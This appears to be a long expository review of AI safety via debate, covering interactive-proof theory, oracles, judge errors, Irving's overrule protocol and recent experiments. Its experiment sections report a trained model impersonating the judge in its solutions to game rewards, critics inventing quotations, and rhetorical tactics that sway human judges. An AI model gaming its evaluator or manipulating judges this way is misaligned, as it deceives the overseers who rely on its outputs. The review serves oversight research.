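1. The prover adds up the expression for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. The judge confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to three.
2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 5, where x + 1 is 6. The prover sends the original expression with x set to 5, which simplifies to 5 − 4y. The judge confirms that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
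3. The judge picks a random number for y, say 7, where 5 − 4y is −23. The judge puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original expression, also gets −23, and accepts.

If the prover had claimed four assignments, it would have had to give a different expression in step 1, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the judge picks x at random from a million numbers, the prover has at most a one in a million chance of escaping there. Otherwise it has to defend another false value in the next step, with equally poor odds. The full method does its arithmetic modulo a large prime and needs extra steps for formulas that alternate "there is" and "for all".

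If the formula includes a question to the biosafety officer, written as a string of bits, the judge would have to ask the officer in the last step a question whose first bit is 5 and whose second bit is 7. No such question exists, because a bit can only be 0 or 1. The missing answer can be defined from the officer's answers to real questions, but for a 200-bit question this could require all 2^200 of them, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A prover with unlimited computing power could do the calculation, but the judge could not check it.

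No cleverer proof can avoid this problem for every oracle. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites Fortnow and Sipser's result that, with a certain oracle, a single prover cannot settle every problem in coNP. coNP lies inside PSPACE and contains the problems whose no-answers a polynomial-time algorithm can check, given the right evidence.

Suppose the prover claims that the officer would approve all 2^100 variants of a plan. If there is one exception, a judge who asks about a few thousand variants will almost certainly miss it. The prover's messages cannot help the judge, because a dishonest prover could send the same ones when there is an exception.

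In a debate, Bob can name the exception and the judge can ask the officer about it, so the proof of Theorem 1 still works with an oracle. The debaters only choose 0s and 1s, so the judge's final test contains only questions that a person could answer. A theorem relativises if it remains true whatever oracle all the parties consult. DEBATE = PSPACE relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute thinks results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement does not apply when the judge is a program whose code everyone can read, which is why the algebraic method could be used there.

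Passing the test is also not enough, since Theorem 1 passes it and obfuscated arguments can still defeat real debaters. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but it does not limit what the debaters can compute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore uses a second oracle to represent the machine's intuitions.

### What "correct" now means

Using an oracle changes what the theorem guarantees. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate treats people's judgements as defining what is correct. The correct answer is then whatever the chosen procedure would output if someone carried it out in full, with real people answering every question.

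Suppose all biosafety officers wrongly believe that the new bacterium cannot pass its genes to its relatives in the soil. The procedure would then output "safe", so the theory would count "safe" as the correct answer, and a debater who argued that the plan is dangerous because of gene transfer should lose. The result might be different if the instructions told the debaters to show the officers the evidence on gene transfer first, but whoever wrote the instructions would have had to think of that.

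This guarantee is still useful. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes its results as replacing very extensive human reflection with a small, fixed amount of human judgement. If the laboratory would trust a year-long review of the plan, it has good reason to want the same verdict in an afternoon, but otherwise the theorem gives it no reason to trust the shorter review.

The theorems take the instructions and the oracle as given, so they do not show that a procedure is the right one. Whoever sets up the debate has to choose both. For the bacterium, that might be the laboratory, a regulator or the company that built the AI system. Suppose a regulator consults officers who weigh the risks against the harm from plastic, while an environmental group consults people who want every route to harm ruled out. The theorems apply equally well to both procedures, even though the two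 debates could reach opposite verdicts.

The debaters could also debate which procedure to use, but that debate would need its own procedure to define the correct answer, so at some point people have to choose one without a debate.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice chooses how to split each claim as the debate proceeds. But people must be able to check easily that the agreed rule for combining her answers suits each split.

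### What questions alone can reveal

Modelling human judgement as a black box also means that no protocol for claims split in this way can save much more work than the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

The proof is easiest to follow for a plan with 300 procedures that is safe only if the officer would approve all of them. Suppose the officer would approve them all, and a checker asks about 30. Then there is at least one procedure that the checker asks about at most 10% of the time. If the officer's answer on that procedure changed to "no", the plan would no longer be safe, but the checker would still see the same answers at least 90% of the time. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, the checker must ask about at least 240 of the 300 procedures.

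For a debate with d levels, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d answers, where ρ measures how easily a few wrong sub-answers can change a conclusion. With ρ = 4, ten levels and an error rate of 10%, the checker needs at least about 839,000 answers, including Bob's predictions. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see every sub-claim in advance.

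The proof requires the bottom-level questions to differ from one another and allows the answer to any of them to change without affecting the rest. Real people's answers are more regular. For example, an officer who approves a way of sterilising flasks in step 12 will probably approve it in step 40. A protocol that relied on such regularities might need far fewer answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as the algebraic method would require, but leaves open whether some weaker assumption would help.

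The limits are stricter with only one prover. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) consider computations that consult a random oracle, which gives an unrelated random answer to each question. They prove that no single-prover method can verify all such computations with much less work than running them, even if it only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

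### Spot checks instead of an opponent

Debate avoids this limit by assuming that one of the two debaters argues for the correct answer. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption particularly worrying, since an overseer may have no trustworthy AI system. They show that a single prover is enough if the procedure is robust, meaning its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

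In their simplest protocol, the prover carries out the whole procedure and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers, which prevents the prover from changing them later. The prover then uses a standard cryptographic method to show that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. Finally, the judge picks some of the questions at random and puts them to the oracle.

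If the procedure is robust, a false output requires many false answers, so random checks are likely to find one. When at least 1% of the answers must be false, about 230 checks will find a false answer at least 90% of the time, whether the procedure has 10,000 questions or ten million.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle represents people, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a few of their answers would mean little. They add that rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, may make many tasks robust.

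Simple repetition does not achieve this for the plan with 300 procedures, as the following table shows. The table assumes that the officer would in fact reject exactly one procedure, and that the other claim needs support from a majority of 99 papers but has it from only 33.

| Procedure | Questions in total | False answers a liar needs | Random checks for a 90% chance of catching the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
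| All 300 procedures must pass | 300 | 1 | 270 |
| The same, with each put to 101 people who all agree | 30,300 | 51 | about 1,340 |
| A majority of 99 papers must support a claim | 99 | 17 | 12 |

Asking 101 people guards against occasional mistakes but multiplies the number of questions by 101. A liar only has to falsify a bare majority of the answers about one procedure, which is a smaller share of the total than before, so the judge would need more checks than the original procedure had questions. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust and whether redundancy can make others so. As with stable decompositions, the good candidates are conclusions with redundant evidence rather than claims that every part of something is safe.

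*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that makes checking less work but still requires robustness. The judge saves a snapshot of the AI system and restores it before each question, so the system's answers cannot depend on what the judge has already asked. In a test on robust computations that asked an oracle up to 67 million questions, the judge typically needed about 76 answers. Checking was faster than running the computation only when the computation asked more than about seven million questions. The oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits, so the experiment does not show whether procedures that consult people are robust.

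### Can anyone do algebra on a person?

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for procedures that are not robust. The judge needs only one answer from the oracle, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple algebraic formula, and must answer at every point where the formula has a value, including points like x = 5 and y = 7 that match no real question. Someone with a complete database can calculate these extra values from its entries, but nobody has a table of all the answers a person would give. A person asked to make up the extra values would be very unlikely to produce ones that fit a single formula.

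Another option is to have the oracle sign its answers. If the oracle is a biosafety officer, the officer signs each judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that a single prover can then convince a judge of the output of any procedure, robust or not. Checking a digital signature is an ordinary computation, so the judge can confirm that an answer came from the oracle without asking the question again.

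But an AI system cannot get a signature on its prediction of what the officer would say. A procedure with 10,000 questions would need 10,000 signed answers from real people. Signatures therefore save the judge's time but not the officer's, which is usually the time debate is meant to save.

The algebraic approach looks more promising when the judge is a program. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. The model's code can be inspected, unlike a person's judgement, and Chiesa and colleagues cite existing methods for proving that a neural network, even a large language model, produced a particular output. The correct answer would then be whatever the procedure outputs given the model's answers to the questions, which may differ from both what people would say and the truth.

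Even then, the judge needs a description of the procedure. Chen and colleagues leave open the problem of verifying tasks that nobody knows how to describe in this way. Doubly-efficient debate allows slightly more, since the AI system can devise its own argument as long as people could check every step.

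## What happens to the result when the judge makes mistakes?

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns making a total of 20 statements, each a choice between two options. The debate can end in 2^20, or 1,048,576, different ways. Theorem 1 assumes that the judge would name the right winner in every one of them.

To force a win, Alice needs a strategy that covers every situation she could face. Bob makes ten choices, so her strategy can lead to 2^10, or 1,024, endings, and the judge has to side with her at all of them. The same is true for Bob. Suppose Alice should win at every ending, but the judge wrongly sides with Bob at the 1,024 endings that one of his strategies can lead to. Bob can then force a win by following that strategy. Errors on about 0.1% of endings are therefore enough to reverse any outcome if they cover every ending that one of the rightful loser's strategies can lead to, and this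 share shrinks as debates get longer.

| Statements | Possible endings | Endings one strategy can lead to | Share of all endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 0.098% |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1,048,576 | 0.000095% |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 0.000000093% |

A single error by the judge can reverse the result of a debate. Suppose that Alice should win at the 1,024 endings that one of her strategies can lead to, and lose everywhere else. If the judge is wrong about one of those 1,024, Bob can steer the debate to it and win every time, even though the judge is right about 99.9999% of all endings.

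A single mistake by the judge can change the result of the prime-counting debate. There are six primes below 16, but suppose the judge believes 15 is prime. If Alice claims six, Bob can keep challenging the range that contains 15 until the dispute is about that number, and the judge will side with him. If she claims seven, she can count 15 as a prime, and none of Bob's challenges will work. Seven is now the winning answer, even though the judge is right about the other 15 numbers. With 64-bit numbers, one mistake among 1.8 × 10^19 would have the same effect.

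*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests measuring how far the judge's verdicts can depart from the ideal before the winner changes. In the 20-statement debate, the minimum number of endings the judge must misjudge to change the winner ranges from one to 1,024, depending on the question.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

If Bob chose his statements at random, he would reach the one bad ending in about one debate out of 1,024. But training rewards him for winning, so a well-trained Bob will reach it whenever he can. A test of the judge on randomly chosen transcripts would almost certainly miss the problem.

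Irving and colleagues saw something similar in a small experiment. Their judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge made far fewer mistakes in these debates than with randomly chosen pixels. With random pixels, the errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits, while the successful lies in the debates were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

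Later work with language models found the same tendency. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI judge, training with current models and protocols will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. In its tests, limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error, which is a drawback when the critic is honest.

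Researchers have known since the 1980s about a related problem in game-playing programs, where searching more moves ahead can give a worse answer. These programs estimate how good each position at the end of the search is, and *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that choosing the best move at each level tends to enlarge the errors in these estimates. Deeper searches seldom give worse answers in practice. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that the problem is worst when players have many moves to choose from, nearby positions differ a lot in value, and the estimates take few distinct values.

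In a debate, a debater can say almost anything at each turn, and the verdict usually has only two values. The main remaining reason to hope that the judge's mistakes won't change the result is the similarity of nearby positions. In chess, a position that is good for White usually has many continuations that are also good for White, so misjudging one position does little harm. A mistake does more harm in a debate about a contract in which every clause matters.

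### Random and systematic errors

The effect of an error also depends on whether the judge would repeat it. Suppose lapses in attention give a judge a 10% chance of misreading any transcript, independently on each reading. Bob cannot steer the debate towards these lapses, because nobody can predict them. If he and Alice play optimally, the verdict is wrong at most 10% of the time, however long the debate. Taking the majority of 11 independent readings reduces this to about 0.03%.

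Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's error as proportional to ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r]/K, where K is the number of judges, ε is the probability that each judge is wrong, and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. With r = 0, a panel of 11 has 91% less variance than a single judge. With r = 0.5, it has only 45% less, and no number of judges can reduce the variance by more than half. The best three-judge panel in the study beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

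*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* extends its protocol to judges whose answers are partly random. In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she has to leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. She claims that three-quarters of people would find such a flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

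The proof needs a condition on the whole procedure because small errors can add up. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K × δ. If the biosafety officer's chance of approving each of the 300 procedures in the earlier plan falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that the whole plan passes falls to 74%, so K is about 300 for small changes. K can be much smaller if the conclusion does not depend heavily on any one answer.

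The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², because detecting an error half as large takes about four times as many answers. The protocol as written needs 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers, or about 20 million when K is 1. A more careful proof could presumably lower that figure, but K = 300 would still require 90,000 times as many answers as K = 1. The honest side has only a 60% chance of winning each debate. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result would raise that to 99%.

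None of this helps with systematic error, where the judge makes the same mistake every time on certain questions. If three-quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound study, asking more raters only makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Lipschitz condition limits the effect of small changes to many answers, but it guarantees nothing when a judge is always wrong about one question, because that changes the answer's probability by 100 percentage points. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lists judges who are wrong about some subset of questions as an open problem.

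Human judges make errors that a debater can exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged one of 68 AI-generated debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: anchoring on early information, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The data could not establish an effect for any single tactic. The experiment kept debates with a tactic only if the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

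A shift of that size can make a larger jury less accurate than a smaller one. If each juror independently has a 55% chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority verdict of 101 jurors is right about 84% of the time. If a tactic lowers each juror's chance to 46.4%, the majority is right only about 23% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with AI judges. When the judges were copies of one model and most had been given the same false belief, majority voting kept the error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not help.

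### Letting one debater overrule the judge

In the May 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a way for debate to tolerate some systematic errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose a set of up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answer to any of them with whatever he likes.

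If Alice's claim is false and relies on human errors, Bob can put the questions humans get wrong in his set and correct the answers. He can also use this power to replace right answers with wrong ones when her claim is true. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which ε-fraction of the questions is answered wrongly.

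Counting primes shows how letting Bob overrule the judge protects against the judge's mistakes but makes the claims Alice can defend less precise. Suppose the questions are whether each number below 16 is prime, and Bob may overrule the judge on one of them. If the judge believes 15 is prime, Bob can defeat the false claim that there are seven primes. But he can also defeat the true claim that there are six, by declaring that 13 is not prime. The most precise claim Alice can be sure of defending is that there are between five and seven. For numbers below a million, with ε at 0.1%, Bob may overrule the judge on 1,000 numbers. There are 78,498 primes in that range, so Alice can defend the claim that there are between 77,498 and 79,498.

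So the protocol tolerates a limited number of mistakes, but only by giving up exact answers. That would be a good trade for many purposes, though it is much less attractive for yes-or-no questions that depend on a few facts.

The rule also requires deciding what "a fraction of all questions" means. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions trained debaters put to the judge. If people are wrong about 0.1% of normal questions, the debaters might ask only questions from that 0.1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time. Developers can watch trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but would still have to assume that people answer those questions well, though they may be strange. The questions also change whenever the debaters learn a new tactic.

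The choice of distribution can decide the result. Suppose that ε is 0.1% in the example of the plan with 300 procedures. If the distribution covers a million biosafety questions that people might ask, Bob can overrule the officer on 1,000 of them, including all 300 about this plan, so Alice can never show that the plan is safe. If the distribution covers only the plan's own questions, 0.1% of 300 is less than one question, so Bob cannot overrule the officer on any of them and the protocol offers no protection.

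Bob also needs a way to specify his set, which may be far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters see the question. Anyone can ask Cliff whether a given question is in the set, and the system restores him to the saved state each time so that his answers stay consistent. To check that the set is small enough, the judge asks Cliff about questions drawn at random from the chosen distribution. If Cliff rejects none of 3,000, the judge can be 95% confident that he rejects fewer than 0.1% overall, and nobody has to answer the 3,000 questions. Irving points out that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. He suggests building Cliff up gradually during the debate but does not know how.

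### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε. Many questions people would want to ask a judge have no known right answer to compare with the judge's.

Irving offered two options for setting ε. The first is to compare the ordinary answers with those of a larger team with more expertise and time, which can give better answers in some cases. This would give some idea of ε, but it requires knowing the distribution of questions, which Irving concedes is hard, and it misses any mistake that the larger team shares. The second is to increase ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then reduce it a little. This finds the largest ε the task can tolerate, which may be smaller than the judge's true error rate. Irving wrote that this option "isn't amazing" but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way.

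Wei Dai also asked what sort of argument survives an ε-fraction of errors, and gave a pessimistic example. In it, the human judge is replaced by an oracle that can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop, and the debate is about whether one particular program stops. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can overrule every relevant one, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

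Wei Dai checked whether Bob could choose his set after seeing the question. Bob can in the version with Cliff, so the objection applies. Irving's reply did not discuss the example. Like the plan with 300 procedures, the example suggests that an argument survives only if its support is spread over more than an ε-fraction of the whole distribution. This requirement is stricter than a stable decomposition, which only limits how much a few wrong sub-answers can affect one particular argument.

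Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple a model of people. Tiredness and stress tend to produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce predictable ones in a chosen direction. That seems right, and a useful assumption about judges would probably have to specify which kinds of question and rhetoric mislead them. The research needed to do this has barely begun. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the cognitive and social properties of the human judgements used in training as "strikingly under-examined" in *AI alignment is a human problem*.

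### Mistaken verdicts during training

In the models so far, the debaters know how the judge will rule. In Lechner and colleagues' model, they must learn this from the verdicts, and mistaken verdicts can do much more damage.

Their proof uses a game in which the same question comes up in every round and the debaters choose from a fixed list of, say, 20 arguments. If the right answer is "no", the judge always rules "no". If it is "yes", the judge rules "yes" only when one of the debaters uses a secret argument from the list. Two cooperating debaters can try two arguments a round, so they need ten rounds to try all 20. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they give five wrong answers and then know the right one.

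Now suppose that the judge may get ten verdicts wrong, and mistakenly rules "no" the first ten times the debaters use the secret argument. To be sure of the answer, the debaters have to try every argument 11 times. That takes 110 rounds, in which they give 55 wrong answers.

Lechner and colleagues prove that this kind of multiplication is sometimes unavoidable. Let d be the maximum number of wrong answers that the best strategy gives when all verdicts are right. For every d, there is a set of possible judges for which k mistaken verdicts force any learner to give on the order of d × k wrong answers. They also show that cooperating debaters never need to give more than 16 × d × k wrong answers on average, so the damage is limited when d is small.

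False feedback does much less damage in ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each guess. If k of those answers are false, a good learner makes about k mistakes, plus an amount that grows only with the square root of k. When 1% of the feedback is false, the learner's error rate approaches 1%. In the secret-argument game with 80 arguments (d = 20), the same 1% rate of mistaken verdicts, or 1,000 in 100,000 rounds, would lead the alternating debaters to give 20,020 wrong answers, an error rate of 20%.

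The judge's mistakes in this game are the most harmful ones possible, since they hide exactly the evidence the debaters need. In another of the paper's examples, the mistakes come at random times. Every question has the same answer, and when the debaters choose their arguments at random, the judge rules correctly three-quarters of the time. By following the majority of past verdicts, the debaters give fewer than nine wrong answers on average, however long they play. But if the judge must also give the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, only half of all verdicts are right. The verdicts then contain no information about the right answer, and the debaters are wrong half the time. More rounds don't help, because the added errors always favor the wrong answer.

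Both examples are artificial, and nobody knows what d would be for a human judge and real debaters. But they show that we can't assume a judge who is wrong 1% of the time will train debaters who are wrong about 1% of the time.

### Is there a threshold of judge performance?

Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that there is a "threshold of judge performance" above which only the debaters' capacity would limit debate in practice. They leave open whether people are above it.

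If "performance" means computing ability, the inference is sound. A judge who can evaluate a formula is already strong enough for debate to solve any problem in PSPACE, and a judge who could solve those problems alone would not let debate solve any others.

But Irving and colleagues are discussing biased judges, so "performance" has to include getting verdicts right. If it means the share of possible endings that the judge gets right, no threshold below 100% works for every debate. In the fragile kind of debate, one error is enough to make the result wrong, and that error is a smaller share of the endings when the debate has more statements. A judge could therefore exceed any threshold below 100% and still be wrong every time two skilled debaters met.

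Some debates do have a threshold. In the 20-statement debate where Alice should win at every ending, suppose that each ending independently has the same chance of being one that the judge always gets wrong. If we work backwards from the end, each pair of statements changes Bob's chance of being able to force a win from b to (2b − b²)². The chance shrinks if it starts below about 38% and grows if it starts above.

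| Truth | Share of endings the judge gets wrong | Chance that Bob can force a win |
|---|---|---|
| Alice should win everywhere | 30% | less than one in a billion |
| Alice should win everywhere | 40% | 99.7% |
| Alice should win at the endings of one strategy only | 0.1% | 64% |

How often a judge can be wrong and still be good enough depends on the question and on where the errors fall. Being wrong about 30% of endings is acceptable for one question, but even 0.1% is too many for another. Theorem 1 does not cover either factor.

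The inference also requires that, on every question the debaters will face, the side with the right answer has a strategy that wins despite the judge's errors. Redundant evidence could make this true, as in the first two rows of the table when the judge is good enough. It would also be true if each reading of any transcript had, say, at least a 60% chance of being right and separate readings were independent. Repeated readings could then make the judge as accurate as anyone wanted, and the threshold would be just above 50%. If the judge's errors are systematic, the 60% condition fails, because the judge is more likely than not to get some transcripts wrong, and a dishonest debater will look for those transcripts.

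Irving and colleagues list several remedies in case people judge poorly, including majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, and training. They also suggest identifying the questions that people cannot judge with confidence. This is the most direct way to satisfy the premise, because developers could then keep those questions out of debates. A majority vote satisfies the premise only if the judges' errors are sufficiently independent.

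They add that skilled debaters would probably try to influence the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify. Liu and colleagues' experiment does not settle this, because only one side in each debate used the manipulative rhetoric. The other side's statements stayed the same, so nobody warned the judge about the tactic.

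## What have experiments shown about the assumptions?

If Theorem 1 were a good guide to practice, then in debates between real AI systems, the debater with the right answer would win more often than its opponent. Judges would do better after a debate than after hearing a single advocate. Longer debates would help more than short ones, and the benefit would last as the debaters became more capable.

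The theorem implies only the first of these outright. With optimal play and an exact judge, the side with the right answer wins every time, so even a 90% win rate would mean that some assumption had failed. A single advocate can settle any problem in NP, so debate should do better than a single advocate only on questions outside NP, if PSPACE contains any. Extra statements help only with questions that need them, and if one counterexample is enough to refute a wrong answer, the debate can end after Bob's first reply. The theorem covers only perfect debaters, so it doesn't show whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters improve from poor to good.

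### Judges who see the whole task

Many debate experiments hide something from the judge, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their debates, one AI model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic says whether it agrees, both argue their positions, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test to compare debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone.

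| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points |
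| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points |

The gains are in points on a 100-point score that averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

Two features separated the three successful pairings from the others. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. Neither was true of the gpt-oss pairing. When only the proposer spoke, its judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said. The judge in Theorem 1 always runs the final test itself, so the gpt-oss judge violated one of the theorem's assumptions. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the pattern.

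Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. The theory gives little reason to expect rebuttals to help much with programming problems, because a program is wrong if it fails on some input, and the critic can name that input in its first message. The result is therefore only weak evidence against long debates. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained either model to win, so the experiment does not show how these judges would cope with a debater determined to deceive them.

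### Debaters trained to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained debaters on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but used the answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, a model earned rewards for solutions that a weaker model, the judge, accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned rewards when the judge rejected the solution.

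At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of new problems, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The gap between debate and the baseline grew with further training. The baseline model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This is good evidence that debate can remain beneficial under training that rewards persuasion, although the result depended on limiting the critic's word count.

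The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help. To test a less able judge, the researchers switched off its hidden reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words. A critique improved this weaker judge's accuracy, and letting the first debater reply to the critique improved it further. After this three-statement debate, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge had been after a single critique. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, the reply had made no difference.

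This is close to a test of limited computation, because the judge saw the same problem as the debaters and lacked only the capacity to work on it. The result fits the idea that extra statements matter when the judge cannot do the remaining work alone. However, the debaters did not behave much like the players in the proof's game. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the first debater responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge also had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, so exposing one false step was not enough to settle the debate. A judge who found a flaw might still have had to solve the problem to know whether the answer was right.

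The researchers also tested how easily a critic can learn to argue for the truth. Using the known answers, they trained one critic to classify solutions and another to lead the judge to the right verdict. The first became accurate, but the second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. This is a reason for caution about Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since learning to recognize a wrong answer was much easier than learning to convince the judge that it was wrong.

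In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play it on questions about long passages. They report that the protocol consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, as the debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Such a failure would not contradict the proof, which does not guarantee that training will find a suitable Bob.

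The experiment is a weak test of the protocol, though. Both debaters started as copies of a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the passages were often several thousand words long. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it to match the verdicts of much larger models, whereas Bob in the original protocol is rewarded for keeping Alice's payoff low. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method, as well as the models' size. Repeating the experiment with much larger debaters would be the obvious way to test this explanation.

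### People as judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on claims about ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Each participant chose an answer before and after the debate. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

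Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about the claim they were judging, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single advocate. Judging from the percentages, the first group had 92 people and the second had 80. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but that group had started about ten points lower. It finished 8.9 points ahead, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. This is decent evidence that people learn something from a debate, but weaker evidence that a debate leaves them better informed than questioning one advocate does.

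After the debate, people still sided with the false claim 42% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, far from the theorem's guarantee.

Results with AI judges varied much more. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate had little room to help GPT-5.2, which had probably already learned most of the facts in training.

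Carro and colleagues point out that their questions were hard because of specialised content, not because they required many steps of reasoning. The experiment therefore tests whether a debater who knows the facts can talk people out of false beliefs. That is relevant to the assumption that the judge makes no mistakes, but no participant had to evaluate a computation too long to do alone.

### Stronger debaters

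Testing the fourth expectation, that the benefit lasts as debaters improve, requires comparing many models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used 13 language models as debaters and judges. The debates had three rounds of argument and covered 20 questions from each of four datasets. When a question came with a source text, the judge could not see the text. The researchers rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, and compared this rating with the model's general Elo rating from a public leaderboard.

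On three of the datasets, models with higher general ratings were better judges, while debaters' skill at misleading judges stayed about the same. On the fourth, neither skill changed much with rating. More capable debaters did not fool judges more often, which is encouraging, but they did not inform them better either. Each result is rough because with only 20 questions, a judge whose true accuracy was 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%.

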